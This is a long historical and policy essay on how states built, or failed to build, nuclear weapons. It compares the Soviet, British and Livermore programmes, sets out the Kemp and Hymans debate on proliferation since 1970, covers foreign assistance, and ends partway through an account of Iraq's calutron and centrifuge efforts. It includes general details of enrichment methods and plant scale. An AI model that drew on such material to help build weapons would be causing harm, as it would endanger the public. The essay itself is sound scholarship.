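In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe and handed over his attempt at a full description of the plutonium bomb, with a detailed diagram. The bomb was first tested in New Mexico the following month. Livermore's newcomers later spent more than two years working out a design from library books. Soviet physicists had a design before the war ended, but still took until August 1949 to test a copy of the American bomb.

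Fuchs went on to help Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut the British off from American help, and in January 1947 their government decided to build its own bomb. Dennis notes that Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Livermore, which opened in September 1952, is a third case, because it could draw on the American stock of fissile material.

| | Soviet Union | Britain | Livermore |
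|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | Fuchs's description and diagram | A manual that veterans of Los Alamos wrote from memory | Los Alamos's documents |
| Staff with weapons experience | None | Several veterans of Los Alamos | A small minority |
| Fissile material at the start | None | None | The American stock |
| Start | August 1945 | January 1947 | September 1952 |
| First successful test | August 1949 | October 1952 | March 1955 |
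| Time taken | 4 years | 5 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months |

### The argument from copying

MacKenzie and Spinardi use the Soviet and British programmes to test their claim that weapon-making depends on tacit knowledge, an argument reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). If documents were enough, a state with fissile material and a detailed diagram should find it straightforward to build a bomb. If they were not, its engineers would have to recreate the missing skill, with no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time. Their copy might also differ from the original, since no document would describe the original completely.

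The Soviet copy fits this account well. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet effort. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Officials asked why Khariton needed as many as the 70 people he requested, but he ended up needing many times that number.

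Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Engineering caused the most trouble, especially the high explosives and the electrical system that set them off. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy, because the scientists knew too little about production. The finished bomb had only minor differences from the American one.

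Soviet scientists may have repeated the experiments because they lacked skill, but they may also have done so because the Soviet leadership did not fully trust its own spies. In 1941 Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and later the bomb project, suspected that reports from agents in Britain were too good to be true and might be a trap. A scientist working for him had good reason to check everything in a stolen document before relying on it, however well he understood it.

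### The Soviet plutonium came last

The other explanation for the four years is that the Soviet Union had very little uranium. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history, stressed this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where their uranium would come from, and they did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946.

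Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on the whole Soviet project early in 1945. By 1951 there were more than 600,000. About half of them were mining uranium or looking for it, about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made fissile material, and most of the others were in construction. Stalin told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of Holloway's book.

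Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Khariton said Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started up on 25 December 1946. The engineers then struggled to produce plutonium in quantity. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a production reactor first ran satisfactorily in the autumn of 1948. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Soviet atomic bomb project* says the first plutonium metal was separated in mid-1949. The first Soviet bomb test followed on 29 August.

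Design work overlapped with all of this. Khariton wrote the specification for the bomb in 1946, and according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, engineers tested its mechanisms in drops before the nuclear test. Historians give no exact date when everything except the plutonium was ready, but of the tasks they do date, plutonium separation was finished last.

Weapons and Warfare, a popular military history site and so a weaker source, attributes the whole delay to the reactor. It reports that Kurchatov and Khariton had planned to finish in two and a half years and that reactor problems added eighteen months. Together these periods make four years, which is the time between Stalin's order for the crash programme on 20 August 1945 and the test in August 1949. The eighteen months may therefore be the total overrun, all of it attributed to the reactor.

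Material and design work can go on side by side, so a simple model of the timetable is:

time to first test ≈ the longer of (time to obtain fissile material) and (time to design and make everything else)

If producing plutonium took the Soviet Union four years, the test would have come in 1949 whether the design took one year or three and a half. The four years are therefore only an upper limit on the time the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they have "no way of knowing" how long design alone would have taken, because every programme they examined except Livermore's had to produce its own fissile material. Their evidence concerns how much work the copyists had to do, not what determined the date of the test.

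Producing the plutonium also took skill. Soviet factories had to learn to make very pure graphite and uranium metal for the reactors. Some of that skill came from German specialists, about 200 of whom the Soviet Union brought back to work on enrichment and other parts of the project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal and received the highest Soviet honour after the 1949 test. Fuchs's diagram of the bomb could not have replaced him, because it did not show how to make reactor fuel.

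### How many years did the spying save?

Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked under Kurchatov, said the intelligence saved "maybe one or two years at most". He added that the Soviet Union had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium itself. Flerov and Khariton both had reason to play down the spies' part in their achievement. But Holloway, who had no such motive, also thinks Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

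He points to the strength of Soviet physics before the war. Khariton and a colleague had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had reached a similar conclusion in 1940, and their memorandum started the British government's work. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a United States Air Force Academy report based on Russian publications, likewise traces the Soviet project's scientific foundation to prewar research.

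The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the Soviet test came nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted. Espionage does not explain all of that difference, because American officials had also underestimated the supply of uranium. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but Soviet prospectors soon found plenty more.

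If the plutonium was the last part of the bomb to be ready, the design information can only have saved time indirectly, by helping Soviet leaders decide what to build. Los Alamos had to change its method for the plutonium bomb late in the project, a crisis that nearly led Oppenheimer to resign. Soviet planners knew by the end of 1945 that the new method worked, so they could invest in plutonium without that risk. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that Fuchs's data and the Smyth Report gave the Soviet team the confidence to try fewer approaches at once. The team cannot have done so for fissile material, where Holloway says the Soviet Union "pursued every path", as the Americans had.

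The Soviet Union plausibly saved one or two years, but this estimate rests on the judgement of people who were there, and there was no Soviet project without spies to compare it with.

### Britain had the veterans

If experienced people mattered most to a programme, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but some helped compile a "working manual" from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he had an outstanding memory and had secretly taken papers with him. William Penney, a mathematician who had joined Los Alamos in 1944, led the British project. *First Waltz* (2014), a history of the bomb that Britain later deployed, credits him with both the formal knowledge and the tacit know-how to pass the essentials on to a new team.

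Britain nevertheless took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union to test its first bomb, measured from each country's formal decision to build one. Britain had begun work on producing plutonium eleven months before its decision.

Historians disagree about how much the British contributed to the American project, and so about how much they learned from it. Lee (*Crucial?*, 2022) quotes an official American history that described the British technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil", and comments that few of the British team would have agreed. The gaps in the British veterans' knowledge were mostly in engineering. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack.

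MacKenzie and Spinardi, who rely here on Margaret Gowing's official history of the British project, count such gaps as evidence for tacit knowledge. But someone at Los Alamos could probably have written down what the crucibles were made of, so the knowledge the British had not brought home was explicit. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept in general terms that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

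Other British problems had more to do with craft. Nobody found a way to stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly. The project often had to invent techniques for building the firing circuits, and the women on the production line then had to master them through practice. In 1944 planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including more than 1,000 on weapons.

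The British bomb also differed from the American one partly by choice. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that a chain reaction might start by accident during that step, and in September 1950 Penney reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's center. He changed it again in 1951. *First Waltz* attributes the redesign to incomplete knowledge, the needs of British production and the technologists' desire to modify things, and reports that the result was more efficient and safer to load than the American weapons of 1946. Because the British improved on the American design, their changes to it are weak evidence that they lacked skill.

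It is harder to say which British task finished last. Gowing describes the final year as "a frantic race against time", with problems in both the design and the plutonium supply solved only at the last moment. The explosives gave satisfactory results in trials only in the summer of 1952, and the test took place on 3 October. Britain was also delayed because it put fewer resources into making fissile material and because other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Hymans's view that management and politics matter most explains these two delays better than either material or tacit knowledge does.

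France is a rough comparison for Britain. It began its weapons programme in about 1955 and tested a plutonium bomb in February 1960, so it took about as long. It does not seem to have copied any earlier weapon, and the French veterans of the Manhattan Project had worked on fissile material, not bomb design. Britain's manual and veterans therefore did not visibly speed up its programme compared with France's. But France had the advantage of knowing from the British test that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb.

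Britain's test did not give it a weapon it could readily use, either. The air force received its first bombs in November 1953, more than a year before it had an operational bomber that could carry them, and did not drop a live one until October 1956. These early bombs were hand-made prototypes, and engineers kept modifying them in service. Peter Jones, a former director of Britain's weapons establishment, said that design takes far more effort than theory and that "making it is the largest task of all".

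### Livermore had the material

Livermore is the only case in which a new team did not have to wait for fissile material. Its core was about forty people from Berkeley, around half of them recently qualified physicists, and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Livermore's first director acknowledged that Los Alamos behaved correctly and gave some technical help, but tension and rivalry between the laboratories made it harder for their staffs to work together in person.

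The new laboratory at Livermore failed in its first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

Dennis takes these failures as a sign of how hard it is even for capable, well-informed people to make a weapon. But he acknowledges that the designers were also trying something new. Both 1953 devices used a compound of uranium and hydrogen instead of the usual metal, apparently in the hope of making a smaller weapon. The failures may reflect inexperience or simply a poor idea, and Los Alamos's own designers might have failed with it too.

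Livermore could also risk failure. It ran its first two tests eleven days apart, whereas the Soviet Union had only just produced its first plutonium metal when it tested its bomb. With so little material, the Soviet team had a strong reason to prefer a proven design, as Khariton did. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have succeeded, and they admit that this counts against a strong version of their view. Designing something new evidently carried more risk than following a known approach, even for a laboratory with every document it wanted.

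Countries often took less time to move from atomic to hydrogen bombs than to build their first atomic bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in making this step did so faster than the Americans, and China needed only three years. By then each had a supply of fissile material and an experienced team, so we can't tell from their speed which helped more. The two effects are also hard to separate in the Soviet and British atomic bomb programs. Comparing those programs suggests that Stalin's willingness to spend money and conscript workers helped more than Britain's Manhattan Project veterans, and the Soviet timetable suggests that plutonium supply limited the pace. But neither country already had fissile material while it was still learning to copy a proven design. Pakistan came closer to that position, since it reportedly received both a warhead design and highly enriched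 uranium from China.

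## Has making nuclear weapons become easier or harder since 1970?

The Soviet Union, Britain and France each took four to six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, when much of the industry they needed did not exist. Countries that started later could read what the earlier ones had published and buy better tools. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. Hymans, who quotes him, writes that the forecast was daring at the time and has since become the standard assumption.

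Two scholars have tested that assumption, with seemingly opposite results. R. Scott Kemp studied the history of the gas centrifuge and concluded that nearly any state could now build one. Hymans studied the pace of whole weapons projects, from the decision to build a bomb to the finished weapon, and found that those since 1970 had been slower and had mostly failed.

### Centrifuges within reach of most states

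*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. Kemp said in a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News that the research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

His finding concerns the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, not the better machines that followed. He judged that nearly every state could build the basic kind without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", and many or most of today's developing countries could arguably muster the same resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention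 of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that thirteen of the twenty countries built their enrichment plants without outside help. The two counts may measure different things, since a country can accept help and still need very few people.

Uranium enrichment plants could be far smaller after the war. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp recalls that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. This is an estimate,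 not a record of what any government paid, and it covers only one stage of making a weapon.

Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, and that governments should pay more attention to the insecurity and desire for status that make states want the bomb. He does not propose abolishing export controls. According to Jenkins, Kemp thinks controls still make a programme harder, because a state that cannot buy machines has to develop them and find their faults itself. Controls can also keep a state from building high-performance centrifuges.

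Kemp conceded to MIT News that "there is still a hard part", which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thought that Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions had held it back, that Iraq's possibly had too, and that the same would happen to a small number of future programmes.

### Fewer bombs and longer waits

Hymans thinks this hard part is the main reason most projects launched since 1970 have failed. He took his list of weapons projects from two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and kept only those he calls dedicated, meaning that the top leadership had decided to get a bomb. He left out states that had only explored the idea, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Nazi Germany.

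He counts a project as starting when the state decides to pursue the bomb. A successful project ends with the first successful nuclear explosion or, if the state did not test, with its first operational weapons. A failed one ends when the state gives up. He made four changes to the list he inherited. He removed Argentina because his own earlier research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He moved Yugoslavia into the dedicated group because of a direct order President Tito gave in 1974. He added Syria, whose project became known only in 2007. He also dated North Korea's success to its 2009 test because he considered the 2006 test a failure.

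This left seventeen projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Three of the ten begun since then succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average.

| Country | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up in 2003 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Operational weapons after 18 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | Operational weapons after 5 years |
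| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | Successful test after 29 years |
| Iraq | 1982 | Ended with the 1991 Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | Apparently ended by an Israeli air strike in 2007 |

The seventeen-year average comes from only three projects, which took between five and twenty-nine years. South Africa's was quicker than Britain's. The average would have hardly changed if Hymans had accepted North Korea's 2006 test, but one more project as fast as South Africa's would lower it to about fourteen years.

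The fall in the success rate is more secure. Hymans admits that all such lists are unreliable, and his early record depends partly on which countries he leaves out. Singh and Way had apparently demoted Yugoslavia because its project never amounted to much, and Hymans restored it for that reason. By the same reasoning, one might add Sweden, Switzerland and Nazi Germany as early failures, which would lower the early record to seven successes in ten, still far better than the later three in ten. One might also remove Iraq and Syria from the later group, because outside force ended their projects, and Iran, because its project was unfinished. That would leave three successes in seven, compared with seven in seven for Hymans's early group.

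### How a ruler can spoil a project

*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013) begins its explanation with scientists and engineers, who work best when they control their own work and when national pride makes them want the project to succeed. The histories of the American, Soviet, British and French bombs all describe teams of this kind, even though the Soviet team worked under a dictator.

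Whether scientists get such freedom depends on the state that employs them. Hymans borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and custom discourage politicians from interfering with technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power belongs to a ruler and the people around him, and officials expect him to interfere. He promotes loyal people over able ones, sets targets for political reasons and keeps his experts divided. The experts become demoralized and make more technical mistakes. A ruler who badly wants the bomb will interfere more, which can slow the project down.

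China looks like an exception. It was poor and isolated, and Mao Zedong's rule was as personal as any, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting work on one and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project and chose people for their expertise while the rest of the government chose them for political loyalty. Hymans argues that the project was closer to failure than it looks. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began two years after the test, badly set back the project to build a nuclear submarine, and the government sent leading scientists and engineers to work on pig farms. If Nie had been merely competent, Hymans thinks, China would probably have had no bomb by the end of that decade either.

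### Other explanations for the slowdown

Export controls and inspections are the obvious alternative explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the year that divides Hymans's two groups. But he points out that inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and that neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence agencies knew about Iraq's large secret programme before 1991. Such weak controls can hardly explain why projects were already failing in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp's history of the centrifuge also casts doubt on this explanation, since many countries developed their machines without needing to import them. Controls may still have had a smaller effect, because they can delay a badly run project more than a well-run one. Kemp told MIT News that technical barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse.

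Attacks and threats of attack fit the timing of the slowdown even less well. The slowdown began two decades before the Cold War ended, but some scholars attribute it to the greater freedom the United States had afterward to threaten preventive war. Individual strikes are harder to dismiss. The Israeli raid on Syria in 2007 may have stopped a project that would otherwise have continued, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025.

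Money explains little about which states succeed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. States that succeeded had an average income of $3,773 per person when they began, compared with $5,520 for those that failed (in 1990 international dollars).

Hymans notes that nearly all the later projects also began in countries that had already run a research reactor for years, while the American, Soviet and British projects began without that experience. India was the only one of the seventeen with ready access to separated fissile material when it began, in 1964, yet it took ten years to set off its first explosion. China started without any and took nine. Taken alone, India's case doesn't fit well with the view that fissile material sets the pace. But its government was aiming at what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and its leaders had doubts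 about going ahead, so some of the ten years may have been spent on politics.

Weak commitment is a more serious rival explanation. It was one of the main points in dispute in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), which contains three reviews of the book and a reply from Hymans. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the world war, and that Brazil may have failed because its need for a bomb faded. Hymans replied that he had tried to hold commitment constant by counting only states whose leaders had decided to build a weapon. He conceded that commitment still varied among these states, but thought its effects were mixed, since Mao's interest in the bomb had brought the Chinese project both resources and interference.

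The remaining possible explanation is that the countries trying to build nuclear weapons changed. The early projects were mostly in rich industrial states, and most of the later ones were in the developing world. Hymans agrees, but he thinks the countries' institutions mattered more than their poverty. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, objected that Hymans had neglected Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry. He also asked why the same government had succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons if its way of ruling was the problem. Missiles and chemical weapons may be easier to build, but Iraq's success with them shows that a badly governed state can finish some complex weapons projects.

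Fuhrmann's strongest example was the Soviet Union, a neopatrimonial state that built its bomb faster than anyone except the Americans. Hymans answered that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome, and that states lie on a spectrum between his two types. He is probably right, but the answer makes his theory harder to test. If a good manager can rescue a project in a state with bad institutions, a critic has to be able to classify both the state and the manager before knowing how the project turned out. Hymans judged both largely from historical accounts of projects whose outcome he already knew. He also used a numerical index of government capacity, which he called "really very crude". His evidence that projects slowed down is therefore better than his evidence for why they did.

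If Hymans is right about the cause, the countries best placed to build a bomb quickly are not the ones US officials usually worry about. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, named South Korea and Japan, US allies with competent institutions, and Hymans agreed.

### Working machines and finished bombs

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kemp counts countries that made centrifuges work, while Hymans counts countries that finished a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never went on to build weapons, so Kemp counts them as successes and they are not among Hymans's seventeen projects.

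A state that can build a centrifuge still has to run a plant of them for months, make the metal parts and design a weapon. Hymans writes that keeping the machines spinning is difficult, and that getting large numbers of people to do such work with enthusiasm and care is harder still. A small team can probably build one working machine without the large, well-run organisation he has in mind.

Both findings could therefore be true, because the technical task may have become easier for any given country while the countries attempting it have become, on average, less able to organise it. Kemp and Hymans both doubt that export controls were the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. They disagree about how common badly run states are. Kemp expects weak institutions to stop "a small subset" of future attempts, while Hymans expects them to slow or stop most.

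Iran's centrifuge failures show how a lack of know-how can limit the production of fissile material. In a television interview in April 2006, which Carrigan cites, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, said that machines had "turned to powder". Engineers found by trial and error that technicians had been handling parts with bare hands, a danger their documents had evidently not mentioned. Each touch left a tiny trace of sweat and skin, which was enough to cause a failure at the speed of a centrifuge. Fabric gloves solved the problem.

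The missing knowledge was easy to write down, although scholars often cite the episode as an example of tacit knowledge. Anyone can follow the instruction "wear gloves." Before the failures, no one in the workshop knew that gloves mattered, much as the British laser builders whom Collins studied did not know that the length of a wire mattered. To find out, the Iranians had to be able to diagnose a fault, which is closer to a real skill. They had enough of that skill to find the cause, after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

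This supports Kemp on the machines. A competent team can discover such things for itself, and dozens of similar faults would add only a few years. But Iran's project was already more than twenty years old in 2006, and a few weeks explain almost none of that. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* offers another reason, which Hymans admits is circumstantial: Iran's best scientists and engineers may not have wanted to make a bomb for its clerical rulers. Early in 2013 Israeli intelligence put the earliest date for an Iranian weapon at 2015 or 2016, and those years passed without an Iranian test. International agreements, foreign threats and the government's own choices also affected the pace, so Iran's case can't show how much of the delay was due to management.

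Finding a fault such as handling parts with bare hands also depends on people reporting it. Kampani argued in the review by McAllister and colleagues that political leaders cannot judge technical work themselves, and that a secret programme keeps out the independent experts who could. Engineers in such a programme can hide failures for a long time, out of fear or ambition.

### Does foreign help speed up a project?

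A state that lacks skilled people could try to get them, or their products, from abroad. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, gave the first systematic evidence that this works. For each year from 1945 to 2000, he recorded which of 156 countries had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He left out research reactors, mining and scientific exchanges. Twelve countries had received sensitive assistance, beginning with China, which the Soviet Union helped from 1958.

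Kroenig used a statistical method that estimates the chance that a country which does not yet have the bomb will acquire it in a given year, and how far each characteristic of the country raises or lowers that chance. The model multiplies the risk by a factor for each characteristic. For sensitive assistance, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other influences, his estimate was:

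risk with assistance ÷ risk without it = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

The risk was thus about 700% higher for a country that had received such help. Among the eighteen countries that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338%, or a factor of about 4.4. This figure is more useful here because it compares countries that were already trying to build weapons, but it is uncertain, as Kroenig's margin of error runs from a slight increase to a factor of about seventeen.

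The uncertainty is unavoidable with so few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only Israel, China and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig removed each of these in turn and got much the same result. He also compared recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, which made the effect look larger. But this method can only match countries on what he measured. If suppliers preferred to help determined, well-organised governments, those qualities caused some of the apparent effect of the help.

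His definition of a recipient also matters, because it excludes Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union, whose spies had been there. It treats small and large amounts of help alike. French assistance to Egypt with plutonium separation counts the same as the enrichment technology, HEU and weapon design that Pakistan received from China. This probably makes the effect of large-scale help look smaller than it is.

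In the same model, industry carries even more weight than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar country below that level. This fits Kampani's criticism that Hymans paid too little attention to industry.

Alexander Montgomery reached a different conclusion about help from A. Q. Khan's network. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), he reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and found that none had significantly shortened its development time, which he attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge. He therefore recommended that governments concentrate on the suppliers at the centre of the network, such as Pakistan, rather than on changing the customers' regimes. Hymans told the roundtable that a later chapter by Montgomery, "Stop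 Helping Me" (2013), used statistical tests and supported the argument that foreign help can hold back a badly managed project. This result favours Hymans's own position, but the chapter's title strongly suggests that he described its direction correctly.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Kroenig's data end in 2000, and he dates Khan's help to Libya and North Korea to 1997, so those countries had only three years to show results. Most of Montgomery's evidence comes from the period that Kroenig's data barely cover.

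The kind of help also differed. Kroenig describes French engineers building a reactor and a separation plant in Israel, while Israeli scientists trained in France and observed French nuclear tests. Soviet specialists trained Chinese technicians. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Kroenig lists access to the supplier's tacit knowledge among the main benefits of such help. Libya, by contrast, bought a great deal from Khan but could use very little of it. Iran's enrichment programme also had Pakistani help, but this evidently did not include advice to wear gloves when assembling centrifuges. Kroenig and Montgomery may both be right if help works when a supplier sends people who stay until the job is done, and otherwise adds little.

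Foreign help can do harm when the state receiving it cannot judge it. In 1948 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, in charge of a secret project to achieve controlled nuclear fusion. Richter built a laboratory on an island in the Andes and later reported success, which Perón announced to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of his country's physicists, and the head of their association offered to serve him only as a member of Richter's firing squad. Hymans does not count Argentina as having tried to build a bomb, but he uses the story in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* to show why a poorly run state may do badly when it recruits abroad. Such a state hears from con men and spies as well as real experts and often cannot tell them apart.

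Scholars also disagree about the effect of ordinary scientific exchange. Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear assistance also encourages the spread of weapons, especially to states that face threats. Hymans thinks it often has the opposite effect in badly run states, because it gives their scientists a chance to leave. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers emigrated, some of whom had trained in Western laboratories, and one leading physicist, Ivan Supek, became a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann answered that it was difficult to think of another country where this had happened. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, makes a broader case for assistance, crediting nuclear supply with strengthening international efforts against the spread of weapons.

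Carrigan looks at the scientists' careers. Her rule is that successful states relied on their own people, but those people could have learned a lot abroad. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, told her that the board had sent him to Karlsruhe to work on Germany's programme for fast breeder reactors, which make plutonium as they run. Hymans considers South Africa the only truly efficient country after 1970. Yugoslav scientists had been to similar laboratories but, unlike them, the South Africans returned to a programme that could use their training.

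Carrigan concludes that Western governments watched for the wrong movement of people. They paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home but took little notice of foreigners who came to Russia to learn. As late as 2003, she writes, Russians had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at their reactor sites. She wanted IAEA members to tell the agency who was going where to work and study.

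Reports of foreign training would be better evidence that a country intends to build a nuclear weapon than that it will succeed. Carrigan finds a pattern of foreign training in Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, all of which built the bomb. She also finds it in Iraq, which had trained engineers, plenty of money and many foreign suppliers, but still had no weapon when war ended its project in 1991.

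## Why did Iraq's purchases not yield a weapon before 1991?

By 1990 Iraq had enough HEU for a bomb, in fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors kept track of this fuel. Iraq also had several thousand nuclear staff, suppliers across Europe and a plan to finish its first weapon in the summer of 1991. It still had no weapon in January 1991, when American-led forces began bombing the country, five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

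Outsiders know this programme unusually well because, after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council told the IAEA to find and dismantle it. Iraqi officials hid equipment and admitted to little until inspectors confronted them with evidence. Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) draws on the IAEA's reports, Albright's own part in the inspections, and interviews with Iraqi and German participants.

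### After Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976. Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was due to start, because Israeli officials believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraqi officials denied this. Iraqi scientists had estimated in 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year, so Iraq would have needed at least four years to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. Israeli estimates were about four times as high, or one significant quantity a year.

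The raid ended that route to plutonium and strengthened the case for enrichment. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the enrichment work, told inspectors that the work could not have gone ahead without the attack. Iraqi scientists had already been studying enrichment, so the raid probably brought them mainly political support. Iraq failed to buy another reactor and began designing its own, but let the project lapse in 1988 because the enrichment programme needed the same people and factories.

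Iraq tried at least five methods of enrichment in the 1980s. Albright's account and the IAEA's reports show how far each line of work had got by January 1991:

| Line of work | Help from abroad | State in January 1991 | Material produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons (electromagnetic separators) | Published American research and a Yugoslav building contractor | 8 of 90 planned production machines installed | About 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, of which 7.3 g was HEU |
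| Gas centrifuges | German drawings, parts and specialists | Single machines tested, no working plant | None kept |
| Gaseous diffusion | Some imported equipment | Cancelled in 1989 | Laboratory traces |
| Chemical enrichment | Copies of French and Japanese processes | Pilot plants designed but not built | Laboratory work only |
| Lasers | Little, because suppliers refused key equipment | Cut back in 1987 | None |
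| Plutonium | French reactor and Italian laboratory | Reactor destroyed, no replacement built | About 5 g of plutonium |

The HEU had an average enrichment of 24%, so it contained less than 2 g of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kg.

### Calutrons from the open literature

The calutron, Iraq's first choice, had produced uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A large magnet bends a beam of uranium, and the lighter atoms separate from the heavier ones because they bend more sharply. The process wastes uranium and needs a lot of labour, but the United States had published much of the technology, and export control lists did not cover the main equipment. Iraqi planners also judged centrifuges too difficult and thought that large machines without fast-moving parts suited their inexperienced engineers.

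Iraqi engineers got a long way by relying mainly on explicit knowledge. They built a small calutron that first separated uranium in January 1986, and some features of their later machines improved on the wartime American design. But they struggled to make the machines work reliably. Inspectors seized monthly progress reports that recorded short circuits, breakdowns and badly made components. In November 1990, one of the better months, three research machines at Tuwaitha began 26 runs, and only 14 got as far as collecting enriched uranium.

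The production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, did worse. Iraq signed a contract for its buildings in 1987, at a cost of about $110 million, and installed the first eight machines in 1990. Albright calculates that in their best month they produced about 5% of what their designers had intended. Iraq had also built a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi builders, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found the other. It contained no machines. Iraq could not train enough staff for two sites at once, and Tarmiya was already understaffed.

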